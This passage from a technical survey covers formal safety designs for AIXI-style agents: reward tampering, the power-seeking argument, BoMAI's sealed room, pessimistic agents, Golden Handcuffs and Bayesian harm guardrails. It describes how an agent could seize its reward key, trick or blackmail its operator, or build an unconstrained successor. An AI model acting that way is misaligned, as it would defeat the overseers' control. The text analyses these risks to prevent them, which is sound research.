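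The reversal that Martin and colleagues found therefore depends on how the designer values missing probability, which is part of the specification. The example also shows that worst-case reasoning can make an agent less careful, because assuming that at least the smaller reward will continue is too optimistic if the interaction really ends in death. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and suggest that a well-founded way of redistributing the missing probability might be better. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* uses a very low possible reward to make its agent cautious.

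Some objectives don't determine any behaviour. Suppose an agent receives no reward until it first takes action 1, and receives $1 - 1/t$ if it does so at step $t$. Without discounting, waiting one more step always yields a slightly higher reward, so no policy is optimal, and an agent that always waits receives nothing. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means that the effect of future events on total utility shrinks to zero as they become more distant.

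### Tampering with the reward

An agent with a stable utility function can still corrupt its inputs. Everitt and colleagues point out that their chess agent might alter the chess program to report victories, even if it leaves its utility function alone. Ring and Orseau modelled this kind of tampering in 2011 with their delusion box, which lets an agent change the percepts it receives. Aslanides's grid contains a small working example, a blue tile that set every later reward to the maximum.

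In 2022, Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that advanced agents would intervene in how their reward is provided. Wyeth and Hutter cite this argument to support the claim that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward the creators chose. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) gives a short version of the argument for AIXI. If a probabilistic program can simulate the world, AIXI's class contains the hypothesis that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. This hypothesis is true, so it will probably come to dominate. If some policy would let AIXI take control of the key, AIXI will find and follow that policy.

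The table separates the assumptions of this short argument. The third and fifth are implicit.

| Assumption | Does it concern the agent's hypotheses? |
|---|---|
| A probabilistic program can simulate the world | Yes, it puts the true environment in the class |
| The hypothesis that reward follows the key comes to dominate | Yes |
| The dominant hypothesis is also right about interventions the agent has never tried | Yes |
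| Some policy would give the agent control of the key | No, this is a fact about the world |
| Control is worth more than doing the task, after allowing for cost and risk | Yes, because the agent acts on its own estimate |
| The agent carries out the policy with the highest expected reward | No, this is AIXI's decision rule |

The third assumption is the most doubtful, because learning theorems cover only what the agent has tried. Suppose the warehouse robot has one hypothesis that its reward depends on the key and another that its reward depends only on the parcels it delivers. Both predict a reward of 0.8 for honest work, so doing it never changes their weights. Seizing the key would bring a reward of 1 forever under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second.

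If the robot can't undo the seizure, it attempts it only when the first hypothesis has more than 80 per cent of the weight. If it can press the key once and then return to work, and its discount factor is 0.99, one trial is worthwhile as soon as that hypothesis has about 4 per cent. A designer who predicts tampering only has to argue that the robot will give the hypothesis a modest weight at some point. To prove that the robot will never tamper, the designer would have to keep the weight below 4 per cent for as long as the robot can reach the key. This supports Wyeth's asymmetry for tampering that the robot can test with little loss of reward, but much less for a single irreversible attempt to take over the world.

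Even so, no theorem can show that every version of AIXI will tamper. A dogmatic prior in favour of honest work would keep AIXI away from the key as long as AIXI expected more than a small minimum of reward from that work, so failure, like safety, depends on the choice of universal machine. The specification alone supports only a conditional prediction, that AIXI will tamper if it expects tampering to bring more reward than any alternative.

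Changing what the designer measures doesn't necessarily remove an agent's incentive to gain power. Cohen and colleagues describe a variant agent that receives no reward and instead tries to make a human operator's forecasts as accurate as possible. Unless the designer isolates it from the outside world, this agent has an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better forecaster.

### Boxed Myopic AI

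In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) try to remove the incentive by changing the agent's horizon and its physical surroundings. Their design, Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. The agent acts in episodes of $m$ steps and maximises only the current episode's reward. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the reward is 0 for all remaining steps.

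The agent can influence the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the episode is over and its rewards are fixed. Nothing the agent causes outside can increase the reward it is maximising, so it has no use for power there. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent unambitious and present it as an exception to the thesis that an agent with almost any goal is likely to seek power.

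BoMAI also learns to do its task. A human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, with a probability that depends on how much the agent expects to learn. This probability falls to zero over time, and in the limit the agent earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include both the true environment and the mentor's policy.

Cohen and colleagues found a gap in their own argument for safety. The reward is stored as a value in a computer's memory, which someone could change later. Under one hypothesis, the reward that counts is whatever value the memory finally contains. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis predicts the same percepts as the intended one. An agent that believed it might trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts a process that eventually alters the memory.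 The agent could try this even though the episodes and the sealed room make outside influence useless, because it acts on what it believes.

In each episode that the mentor doesn't control, BoMAI plans with its single most probable hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them, so the designers need that hypothesis to be benign. In a benign hypothesis, the reward corresponds to some feature of the real world that the agent's actions in the current episode can't affect through the outside world.

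Cohen and colleagues favour benign hypotheses by penalising the memory a hypothesis uses during an episode. Each hypothesis is a program with two working tapes, an unlimited one that it can use only between episodes and one of $\ell$ cells that it uses during them. Its prior weight is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where the designer chooses $\beta$ between 0 and 1. A program that simulates only the room during an episode can wait until the episode is over to simulate the outside world. A program in which outside events affect the current rewards has to simulate those events during the episode, which should take more cells. If it needs ten more, a $\beta$ of 0.01 reduces its weight by a factor of $10^{20}$.

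Their theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\big(\text{there is an episode } i_0 \text{ after which } \hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is always benign}\big) = 1$$

where $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ is the most probable hypothesis at the start of episode $i$. The proof combines three facts. The leading hypothesis eventually becomes as accurate as one likes about the histories that the agent's own behaviour produces. For a small enough $\beta$, it is very likely that the leading hypothesis eventually uses no more memory than the true environment. And by assumption, every sufficiently accurate hypothesis that isn't benign uses more memory than the true environment. A leading hypothesis that wasn't benign would therefore need both more memory than the true environment and no more.

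Cohen and colleagues call the assumption about memory the Space Requirements Assumption. The designer chooses the room, the length of an episode, the decision rule and $\beta$, but the assumption describes the contents of every accurate hypothesis in an infinite class. With the theorem, the designer doesn't have to read the leading hypothesis, but the result still depends on more than the specification. The assumption could fail if a program saved memory by misrepresenting very rare events in the room, then used that memory to simulate the outside world crudely. Cohen and colleagues assume that this becomes impossible once the program is accurate enough.

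In the 2021 version, Cohen and colleagues offer tentative evidence from a public leaderboard of learning agents. For each of ten simulated environments, they took the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median, and compared the width of its largest layer with the environment's number of state variables. Environments with more variables generally needed wider networks. A car on a hill, with two variables, needed a width of 20, and a two-legged walker, with 24, needed 400. The pattern is loose, since a pendulum with three variables needed only 8, and a harder course for the same walker needed 1,600. None of these comparisons tests whether simulating a room together with its surroundings takes more memory than simulating the room alone, and they propose a test of this kind as the next step.

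An unambitious agent can still misbehave inside the room. BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, which are correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise errors. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people can detect and correct such failures by trial and error. They are more concerned about blackmail, in which the agent threatens to cause harm outside the room unless it receives a high reward. It would have no reason to withdraw the threat, because it doesn't care what happens outside. They answer that the operator could prevent the harm by doing nothing after leaving the room, so the threat would hardly be credible. This relies on the operator recognising the plan, but the agent might use the operator without the operator's knowledge.

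The theorem gives no bound on $i_0$, the episode after which the leading hypothesis stays benign. For earlier episodes, Cohen and colleagues offer only informal reasons for confidence. They expect the agent to learn, perhaps in episodes that the mentor controls, that it receives no more reward once the door opens. They expect this to happen long before the agent knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

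The memory penalty may also lengthen this period, because it applies to the true environment too. If simulating the room takes a million cells, a $\beta$ of 0.5 gives the true environment so little prior weight that a mixture could make up to about 0.7 million nats of total prediction error. With a $\beta$ of 0.01, the limit is about 4.6 million nats. BoMAI follows its leading hypothesis instead of a mixture, but the data must still outweigh the penalty before the true environment can lead. A harsher penalty therefore makes eventual safety more probable but may also delay it.

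## The view that built-in caution and a trusted mentor give a guarantee

By BoMAI's theorem, the leading hypothesis will be benign after some unspecified episode. Michael Cohen and Hutter next looked for a guarantee that holds from the first step. They accepted that an agent cannot always tell which untried actions lead into traps, so they gave it a decision rule under which it assumes the worst about anything new, and a mentor who acts when no choice is acceptable under the rule. On this view, a designer doesn't need to know which hypotheses will lead because, whichever they are, the agent will also give enough weight to a hypothesis that predicts the worst after an action it takes for the first time.

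### Planning against the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define a pessimistic agent. At each step it ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight and collects them from the top until their combined weight exceeds $\beta$, a number below one that the designer chooses. It then follows the policy whose lowest value among the collected hypotheses is highest:

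$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta}\; V^\pi_\nu(h)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the collected set and $h$ is the history so far. Suppose the delivery robot knows that the long corridor is worth 0.5. The short corridor is worth 1 under its leading hypothesis, which has weight 0.9, 0.3 under a second with weight 0.08, and 0 under a third with weight 0.02. An ordinary Bayesian agent values the short corridor at the weighted average, 0.924, and chooses it. With $\beta = 0.95$, the pessimistic agent collects the first two hypotheses, values the short corridor at 0.3 and stays with the long one.

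Such an agent would rarely explore, so the mentor has to show it what is worth doing. At each step the agent draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor's policy from its posterior, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get if both were true. It defers to the mentor if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability one, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and the probability of deferring falls to zero.

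### A model that differs only after the event

The safety theorem concerns an event $E$, a set of histories that each end in an action. The robot might, for example, send the command that unlocks the side door. The theorem states that the probability that the agent, acting without the mentor, never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w_\mu}$$

where $c_E$ is a positive constant that depends on the event.

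The proof uses a hypothesis $\mu_E$ that matches the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. Until $E$ happens, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ predict the same percepts, so Bayes' rule keeps the ratio of $\mu_E$'s weight to $\mu$'s weight at its initial value, $c_E$. The reciprocal of $\mu$'s weight does not rise on average, so by a standard inequality, the probability that $\mu$'s weight ever falls to $\delta$ times its initial value $w_\mu$ is at most $\delta$. Therefore, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the weight of $\mu_E$ stays above $\delta c_E w_\mu$ until $E$ happens.

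The hypotheses outside the collected set weigh less than $1-\beta$ in total. If the designer makes $1-\beta$ no larger than $\delta c_E w_\mu$, the set must include $\mu_E$. Any policy that causes $E$ now is worth 0 under $\mu_E$, so its worst-case value is 0. If some other policy has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it. Otherwise, the agent defers to the mentor.

The designer never has to write down $E$, and one setting of $\beta$ works for all events whose $c_E$ is large enough. This also removes the agent's reason for seeking unprecedented powers, since a plan that requires $E$ has no value to it once $E$ occurs. But the agent can still act differently from its mentor. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually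 chooses heads more than half the time.

A designer cannot check whether a given $\beta$ is high enough, because that depends on $w_\mu$, which nobody knows. For $w_\mu = 2^{-100}$, $c_E = 2^{-50}$ and a failure probability of 1 per cent, $1-\beta$ must be at most $7 \times 10^{-48}$. Cohen and Hutter reply that letting the mentor act for a long initial period could raise the weight of the true environment before the agent takes over.

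### Golden Handcuffs

Aram Ebtekar and Cohen removed $w_\mu$ from the safety bound in April 2026. Their agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* averages over all its hypotheses, as AIXI does. The rewards it receives lie between 0 and 1, but its hypotheses can predict rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number that the designer chooses. After a long run of good rewards, the agent can gain little by changing its behaviour, and under some of its hypotheses it could lose a great deal.

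For most of its life the agent follows what Ebtekar and Cohen call the optimizing policy, which maximises expected reward in the mixture. One or more mentors take over on two kinds of occasion:

- If the highest value that any policy has in the mixture is $-1$ or less, a mentor chooses the action for that step.
- At step $t$, unless a mentor is already in control, the agent starts a longer visit by a randomly chosen mentor with probability $t^{-1/3}$. The visit lasts $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

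Suppose $L = 1{,}000$ and the agent expects a reward of 0.9 per step unless something goes permanently wrong. If the mixture assigns probability $p$ to receiving $-1{,}000$ from now on, the value is $0.9(1-p) - 1{,}000p$. This reaches $-1$ when $p$ is about 0.19 per cent, so even a fairly small probability of disaster is enough for the agent to call a mentor.

The random visits let the agent learn how well the mentors' policies do, and they become rare only slowly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a visit at step one million lasts about 230 steps and the average gap between visits is about 100 steps, so the mentors act 70 per cent of the time. That share falls to about 26 per cent at step one billion and 4 per cent at step one trillion.

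### Measuring how new a moment is

The safety proof needs a measure of novelty. Imagine a program that reads the history from the beginning, one bit at a time, without knowing where it ends. The program has to halt at exactly the present moment, neither earlier nor later. The length of the shortest program that manages this is the stopping complexity of the history, a concept that Vladimir Vovk and Dusko Pavlovic introduced in 2017. In symbols,

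$$K_{\text{stop}}(x) = \min\{|p| : U(x,p)\downarrow\}, \qquad M_{\text{stop}}(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(x,p)\downarrow} 2^{-|p|}$$

The arrow means that the universal machine $U$ halts after reading all of $x$ and all of the program $p$, and nothing more. $M_{\text{stop}}$ is the stopping probability, the chance that a program made of coin flips makes $U$ halt exactly at the end of $x$. It is at least $2^{-K_{\text{stop}}(x)}$, because the shortest program contributes that much to the sum.

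Suppose the warehouse robot has worked for three million steps and then sends the unlock command for the first time. A program can inspect each action and halt at the first unlock command. If that program is 20 bits long, the stopping probability is at least $2^{-20}$, and the same bound would hold if the first unlock command came at step 30. Nothing remarkable happened one step earlier, so the shortest program that halts there may be one that counts to 2,999,999, which takes about 30 bits plus a constant.

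A random program can halt at only one point in a given history, so the stopping probabilities along that history add up to at most one. Therefore, at most $2^{20}$ points (about a million) can have a stopping probability of $2^{-20}$ or more, even if the history is infinite.

### Why a mentor acts at novel moments

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the optimizing policy never acts at a history whose stopping probability is too high, and never chooses an action that would make it too high.

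Some programs in the mixture start with a fixed header $i$, which makes the machine run two other programs, $p'$ and $q$, side by side. $p'$ generates percepts like any other environment program, while $q$ reads the resulting history and may halt. Until $q$ halts, the machine passes on the percepts from $p'$. After that, every reward is $-L$.

The next step is to work out how much weight these programs have. The mixture is what the universal machine outputs when coin flips supply its program. They spell out the header with probability $2^{-|i|}$. The flips for $p'$ reproduce the percepts in $h$ with probability $\xi(h)$, the same probability that the whole mixture gives them. The flips for $q$ make it halt exactly at the end of $h$ with probability $M_{\text{stop}}(h)$. Let $F$ be the event that all rewards from now on are $-L$. The mixture's probability that $h$ occurs and $F$ follows is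 at least the product of these three numbers. Dividing by $\xi(h)$ gives the probability of $F$ after the history $h$:

$$\xi(F \mid h) \;\ge\; \frac{2^{-|i|}\, M_{\text{stop}}(h)\, \xi(h)}{\xi(h)} \;=\; 2^{-|i|}\, M_{\text{stop}}(h)$$

The third step turns this into a value. If $F$ occurs, the value is $-L$, and otherwise it is at most 1. Hence

$$V^*_\xi(h) \;\le\; 1 - (L+1)\,\xi(F \mid h) \;\le\; 1 - (L+1)\,2^{-|i|}\, M_{\text{stop}}(h)$$

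The right-hand side is $-1$ or less whenever $M_{\text{stop}}(h) \ge 2^{|i|+1}/(L+1)$, and a mentor then chooses the action.

The same calculation applies to $ha$, the history followed by an action $a$. If the optimizing policy is in control, the best available value is above $-1$. The action the policy chooses has that value, so $M_{\text{stop}}(ha)$ is below the threshold.

To get from novelty to events, let $K(E)$ be the length of the shortest program that decides, for any history, whether it belongs to $E$. Adding a few bits turns this recogniser into a program that halts when $E$ first happens. If the action $a$ would cause $E$ for the first time, $M_{\text{stop}}(ha)$ is therefore at least $2^{-K(E)}$, up to a constant factor. Let $C$ collect all the constants, including $|i|+1$. If

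$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

then the optimizing policy never triggers $E$ until one of the mentors has done so.

A single value of $L$ covers every event with a short enough recogniser, including events the designer never thought of. One such event might be pressing the key that controls the robot's reward. The optimizing policy would not make the first press even if 99 per cent of the weight belonged to a hypothesis under which pressing the key brings the maximum reward.

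### What the safety bound does not contain

The final inequality contains $L$, $K(E)$ and $C$, but neither $w_\mu$ nor the posterior weight of any hypothesis. These weights disappear when $\xi(h)$ cancels in the second step. Any hypothesis that has gained weight has copies in the mixture that behave identically until a novel moment and give $-L$ afterwards. Until that moment, the data raise the weights of the original and its copies by the same factor, so learning can never make the copies negligible relative to the original.

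The proof also requires no assumptions about the true environment, including realizability. The guarantee holds for every history, with no exception for unlikely ones, even if no program could generate the percepts or an adversary chose them. Among the results so far, this is the clearest guarantee that follows from the agent's specification.

The agent's competence does depend on the true environment. Ebtekar and Cohen assume that $\mu$ has positive weight and never produces a negative reward, and add up the squares of the agent's shortfalls in value relative to the best mentor. They show that the expected total over $T$ steps grows no faster than $T^{2/3}\ln T$. For a single mentor the largest term, when $L$ is large, is about

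$$\Big(4\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu} + 6\Big) L^2\, T^{2/3}$$

Each shortfall is at most 1, so the bound is informative only if it is below $T$. With $L = 2^{50}$ and $w_\mu = 2^{-100}$, it falls below $T$ only after about $5 \times 10^{97}$ steps. A designer can therefore have the safety guarantee from the start without a useful estimate of when the agent will be as good as its mentor.

The safety bound depends on the choice of universal machine through $C$ and the length of the recogniser. A header that runs two programs side by side might take 30 bits on one machine and 3,000 on a contrived one. A dogmatic prior also comes from a universal machine, so it may lengthen the header but cannot remove the composite programs from the mixture. The theorem therefore holds for every universal machine, although each one requires a different $L$. A designer can bound the lengths of the header and recogniser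 in advance, but not $w_\mu$. Writing the header and counting its bits gives an upper limit on $|i|$, and writing any recogniser for $E$ gives one on $K(E)$. For catastrophes that nobody has described, the designer still has to guess how long a recogniser would be.

### The cost in deferrals

A large $L$ makes the agent call its mentors often. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps at which the value is $-1$ or less is at most

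$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

The value can fall to $-1$ only if the mixture assigns a probability of at least $1/L$, averaged over the agent's horizon, to a future reward being negative or never arriving. The true environment always delivers a nonnegative reward, so each such step involves a prediction error, and the dominance bound limits the total error to $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. The bound on the number of such steps also depends on the horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, because doubt about the same future reward can lower the value at many successive steps. If an agent weighted all future rewards equally, its value might stay low for far longer, since its confidence that no negative reward will ever come can grow more slowly than any computable function.

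If $K(E) = 50$ and we set $C$ to 0 for simplicity, then $L = 2^{50}$, or about $1.13 \times 10^{15}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w_\mu = 2^{-100}$, the bound is $1.13 \times 10^{15} \times 100 \times 69.3$, or about $7.8 \times 10^{18}$ steps. At one step per second, that is almost 250 billion years.

An upper bound can be far too high, but the safety theorem also implies a minimum. An event that happens for the $n$-th time needs a halting program that contains the number $n$, which is slightly longer. For the $n$-th occurrence, the optimizing policy can trigger $E$ only if

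$$n \log^2(n+1) \;>\; L \cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}$$

with logarithms to base 2. Now consider the event "the agent takes an action". Its recogniser accepts every history that ends in an action, so it is very short, and the event happens for the $t$-th time at step $t$. The optimizing policy therefore cannot act at all until $t\log^2(t+1)$ exceeds $L \cdot 2^{-C}$, if the length of this recogniser counts as zero. When $L = 2^{K(E)+C}$, the constant $C$ cancels and the limit is simply $2^{K(E)}$.

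| $K(E)$, in bits | Opening steps that the mentors must take | Expected steps with a value of $-1$ or less, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 7.1 million |
| 20 | about 6,500 | 7.3 billion |
| 30 | about 2.4 million | $7.4 \times 10^{12}$ |
| 50 | about $7 \times 10^{11}$ | $7.8 \times 10^{18}$ |

The last column uses $C = 0$. In the bottom row, the mentors have to act for at least 23,000 years at one step per second, so this long time isn't just due to a loose upper bound. Fifty bits is also very short for a program, about six typed characters. A 100-byte recogniser would have 800 bits.

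Designers have some ways to reduce what the guarantee requires. A recogniser can use information in the history. Suppose the operator shows the robot a list of twenty forbidden command codes as its first observation. A recogniser for the event "the robot sends a command from the first observation" has to compare codes, but it doesn't have to contain any of them. Recordings of the mentors' past work in the same environment could also supply some of the opening steps.

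### Gaps in the protection

The protection weakens each time $E$ happens. If $L$ is exactly $2^{K(E)+C}$, the protection covers only the first occurrence. Adding ten bits to the exponent makes $L$ about a thousand times larger and extends the protection to the first 37 occurrences. Once a mentor has unlocked the side door for a delivery, the agent may learn that unlocking it is harmless and soon do so itself, including at night. The designer would have to hope that "unlocking the side door at night" also has a short enough recogniser and that no mentor has ever done it.

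The theorem is also weaker for events that appear in percepts. It prevents the agent from sending an unlock command, which is an action, but a smoke alarm sounds after the action that causes it. The alarm makes the history novel, so a mentor takes over at the next step. Ebtekar and Cohen note that the mentor could then take any precaution, including shutting the agent down. This may be too late if the action has already started a fire.

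The same inequalities offer some prevention. Suppose the optimizing policy chooses an action after which the mixture predicts a first alarm with probability $p$. Since the value after an alarm would be very low, the action can have a value above $-1$ only if $p$ is less than about $2^{K(E)+C}/(\gamma L)$. Ten extra bits in the exponent of $L$ keep $p$ below 0.1 per cent. But $p$ is a prediction, so it depends on the hypotheses that have gained weight. If they wrongly predict that a new action is harmless, an alarm may in fact be almost certain. The guarantee is independent of learned hypotheses only for events that the agent completes by acting. Even then, it covers only events in the agent's history, and an event in the warehouse may leave no trace there.

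The agent cannot tell harmless novelty from dangerous novelty. If a robot finds a packing method that no mentor knows, and a short program can recognise the method's first use, the handcuffs prevent the robot from using it. A more adventurous mentor could try the method first, but someone would have to establish that this mentor is safe. Ebtekar and Cohen leave it to experiments to show whether any value of $L$ balances safety and performance acceptably.

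The mentors don't have to recognise every dangerous action, but they must never take one. This is easier than approving the agent's plans, because a cautious worker may avoid a hazard without being able to explain it. However, the mentors have to act safely in situations the optimizing policy has created. The policy might stack parcels so high that a mentor's next routine movement topples them. The theorem would still hold, because a mentor caused the accident. The optimizing policy also plans as if no mentor will interrupt it, so a mentor may have to take over halfway through a plan that is safe only when complete.

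For a mentor who follows a short program, the event could be "the agent takes an action that no mentor would ever take". The optimizing policy then never takes such an action if $L$ is large enough. No short program is known that a human mentor follows, so the required $L$ could be enormous.

Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints. If starting another agent is unprecedented and easy to recognise, the theorem blocks the first attempt. But if the mentors routinely start programs, a successor may look like just another program, and a mentor who later takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop it.

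### What remains after approximation

Like AIXI, Golden Handcuffs is incomputable. The pessimistic agent of 2020 has a computable version, in which Cohen and Hutter restrict the hypotheses to programs that run within given limits on time and memory. Their theorem then covers events that a program can recognise within similar limits. They provide an algorithm that approximates the agent's policy, but Ebtekar and Cohen describe the result as still very slow.

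A practical system would use a trained predictor in place of the mixture. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, asks which guarantees survive this change. The analysis covers episodes of a fixed length and assumes that, averaged over the training data, the predictor loses at most $\eta$ bits more per episode than the ideal mixture. Even so, its total error in a particular environment can be of the order

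$$\kappa\,\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$$

The factor $\kappa$ (kappa) measures how much more often the deployed agent reaches some history than the policy that collected the training data did. The exponential factor appears because a predictor can have a low average loss and still make a large error in a rare environment. A predictor that fails only in an environment with weight $2^{-100}$ loses almost nothing on average, but the agent might be in that environment. Suwandi proves that infinitely many computable environments lead to errors of this size, and that requiring the predictor to be computable does not prevent them.

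Decisions about deferring are especially sensitive because $L$ is so large. Suwandi shows that, for returns between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's value is at most about $\sqrt{0.35\,\eta}$ when training covers the policy's histories as well as possible. If values range from $-2^{50}$ to 1, this bound is about $2^{50}$ times larger. For the bound to stay below 1, $\eta$ must be at most about $2 \times 10^{-30}$ bits per episode, which is far too small for anyone to verify by testing.

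A designer who knows that the predictor's values are wrong by at most $b$ can make the agent defer whenever the predicted value is $-1+b$ or less. The agent will then defer whenever the ideal agent would. But this does not guarantee that it avoids the event. Suwandi gives a counterexample, an environment in which an approximate agent defers whenever the ideal one does and still fails to avoid the event.

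### Bounding harm with the worst plausible hypothesis

Another way to build in caution is a guardrail, a separate check that can reject an action before the agent takes it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how such a check could bound the probability of harm when the true environment is unknown. Each hypothesis about the environment assigns a probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and the guardrail uses the highest probability among the plausible hypotheses.

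They call a hypothesis plausible if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. Suppose $\alpha = 0.05$ and four hypotheses have the weights and harm probabilities below.

| Weight | Share of the weight down to this row | Probability of harm | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.001 | Yes |
| 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.01 | Yes |
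| 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 | No |

The weighted average is about 5 per cent, but the highest probability among the plausible hypotheses is 40 per cent. If the designer's limit is 10 per cent, a guardrail that uses the average allows the action, and one that uses the maximum rejects it.

The theorem states that if $\alpha < \delta w_\mu$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the maximum is never below the true probability of harm, at any step or for any action. The proof relies on the same fact as the 2020 theorem, that the weight of the true hypothesis probably never falls to $\delta w_\mu$. While it stays above that level, the true hypothesis counts as plausible, so the maximum includes its probability of harm. If the data are independent draws from a fixed source, the guardrail can eventually use a simpler check, based only on the hypothesis with the largest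 product of weight and harm probability.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated game with ten levers, in which a reward above a certain level causes an explosion and ends the episode. The player starts with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about how the levers give reward, so the theorem applies only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.001. Over 10,000 episodes, values of $\alpha$ close to zero, which include the range the theorem covers, led to few explosions but also little reward, because the guardrail rejected almost every action. Values close to one allowed frequent explosions. In the middle range, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the weighted average, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer.

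This bound depends on learned hypotheses in a way that the Golden Handcuffs bound does not. The guardrail has to find every plausible hypothesis and calculate how much harm each one predicts. For $w_\mu = 2^{-100}$ and $\delta = 0.01$, $\alpha$ must be below $8 \times 10^{-33}$, so the search would have to include extremely improbable hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues list efficient search, errors in the learned predictor and excessive caution among the open problems.

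| Design | What the designer sets | When the safety bound holds | Does it need $w_\mu$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent | $1-\beta \le \delta c_E w_\mu$ | With probability at least $1-\delta$ | Yes |
| Golden Handcuffs | $L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$ | In every history | No |
| Harm guardrail | $\alpha < \delta w_\mu$ | With probability at least $1-\delta$ | Yes |

In return, the guardrail can distinguish harmful new actions from harmless ones, as long as its hypotheses do. It can also remain cautious when its data have more than one interpretation. For example, the harm record might show actual harm under one hypothesis, but only what someone entered under another. Both hypotheses predict the same data while the record is accurate. If $\alpha$ is small enough, both remain plausible, and the guardrail uses whichever predicts more harm.

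Later work moved away from searching for the worst hypothesis. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that keeps a Bayesian posterior over competing explanations so that it doesn't become overconfident in one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a safety argument for such a predictor. Training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers, and a guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm too much compared with staying silent. For example, if the predicted probability of harm rises from 1 to 2 per cent, the log-odds rise by about 0.7.

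Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would cause harm despite the guardrail. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are rare and that nothing in training favours them, but the theorem takes both points as assumptions about the predictors and the training process. The bound therefore doesn't follow from the specification of an ideal agent alone.

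The 2026 theorem also measures harm differently from the 2024 guardrail, which is meant to bound the probability of harm in the true environment. The theorem's result is relative to the posterior, the best estimate available from the data, so it does not cover mistakes caused by missing data. For example, if the data contain no case in which an unlocked side door led to a theft, the posterior may put the risk at one in a million, and a perfectly trained predictor would let the robot open the door.

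## The view that someone must be able to read the hypotheses

The harm guardrail needs a probability of harm from every plausible hypothesis, but AIXI's hypotheses are programs that output only percepts. If one of them simulates a warehouse in which a parcel injures a worker, the injury exists only as a pattern in the program's memory, in a format nobody chose. A designer who wants a theorem about the worker, and not just about the robot's sensor record, has to specify which pattern represents the injury. On this view, guarantees about the world require hypotheses that a person, or a procedure written by a person, can read. Some supporters argue from what goals refer to, and others from how engineers build things they can trust.

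### Looking for diamonds in a program

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) considers an agent that should make diamonds, rather than one with a goal that is hard to define, such as human flourishing. The agent's score is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, summed over time. This score is precise, but it counts atoms, and an environment in AIXI's theory is a program together with a record of actions and percepts. Someone has to find the atoms in that program and record before the score can be computed.

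*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this the ontology identification problem, where an ontology is the set of basic things that a model or a goal refers to. It leaves open how to find the goal's ontology in a given world model and which kinds of world model make this possible.

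AIXI's hypotheses are programs, which are very hard to read. The article *ontology identification*, on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent that sees through a webcam. The only part of a program whose meaning we know is its output, which has to match the bits from the webcam. One program might store a list of atoms and their positions, and another might store a quantum state from which atoms emerge only approximately. A third might simulate a distant universe whose inhabitants try to predict the webcam's bits. To count diamonds using that program, a utility function would have to decode the universe, find its inhabitants and extract from their thoughts an estimate of how many diamonds surround AIXI, if they had made one.

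### An agent that believes only in atoms

A designer could avoid this search by choosing the format in advance. The same article describes AIXI-atomic, a variant whose hypotheses are all simulations of classical atoms. Each atom has a type number, such as 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it bonds to. The utility function counts type-6 atoms whose list contains exactly four other type-6 atoms. The designer also supplies a rule that converts the simulated light reaching the webcam into predicted percepts.

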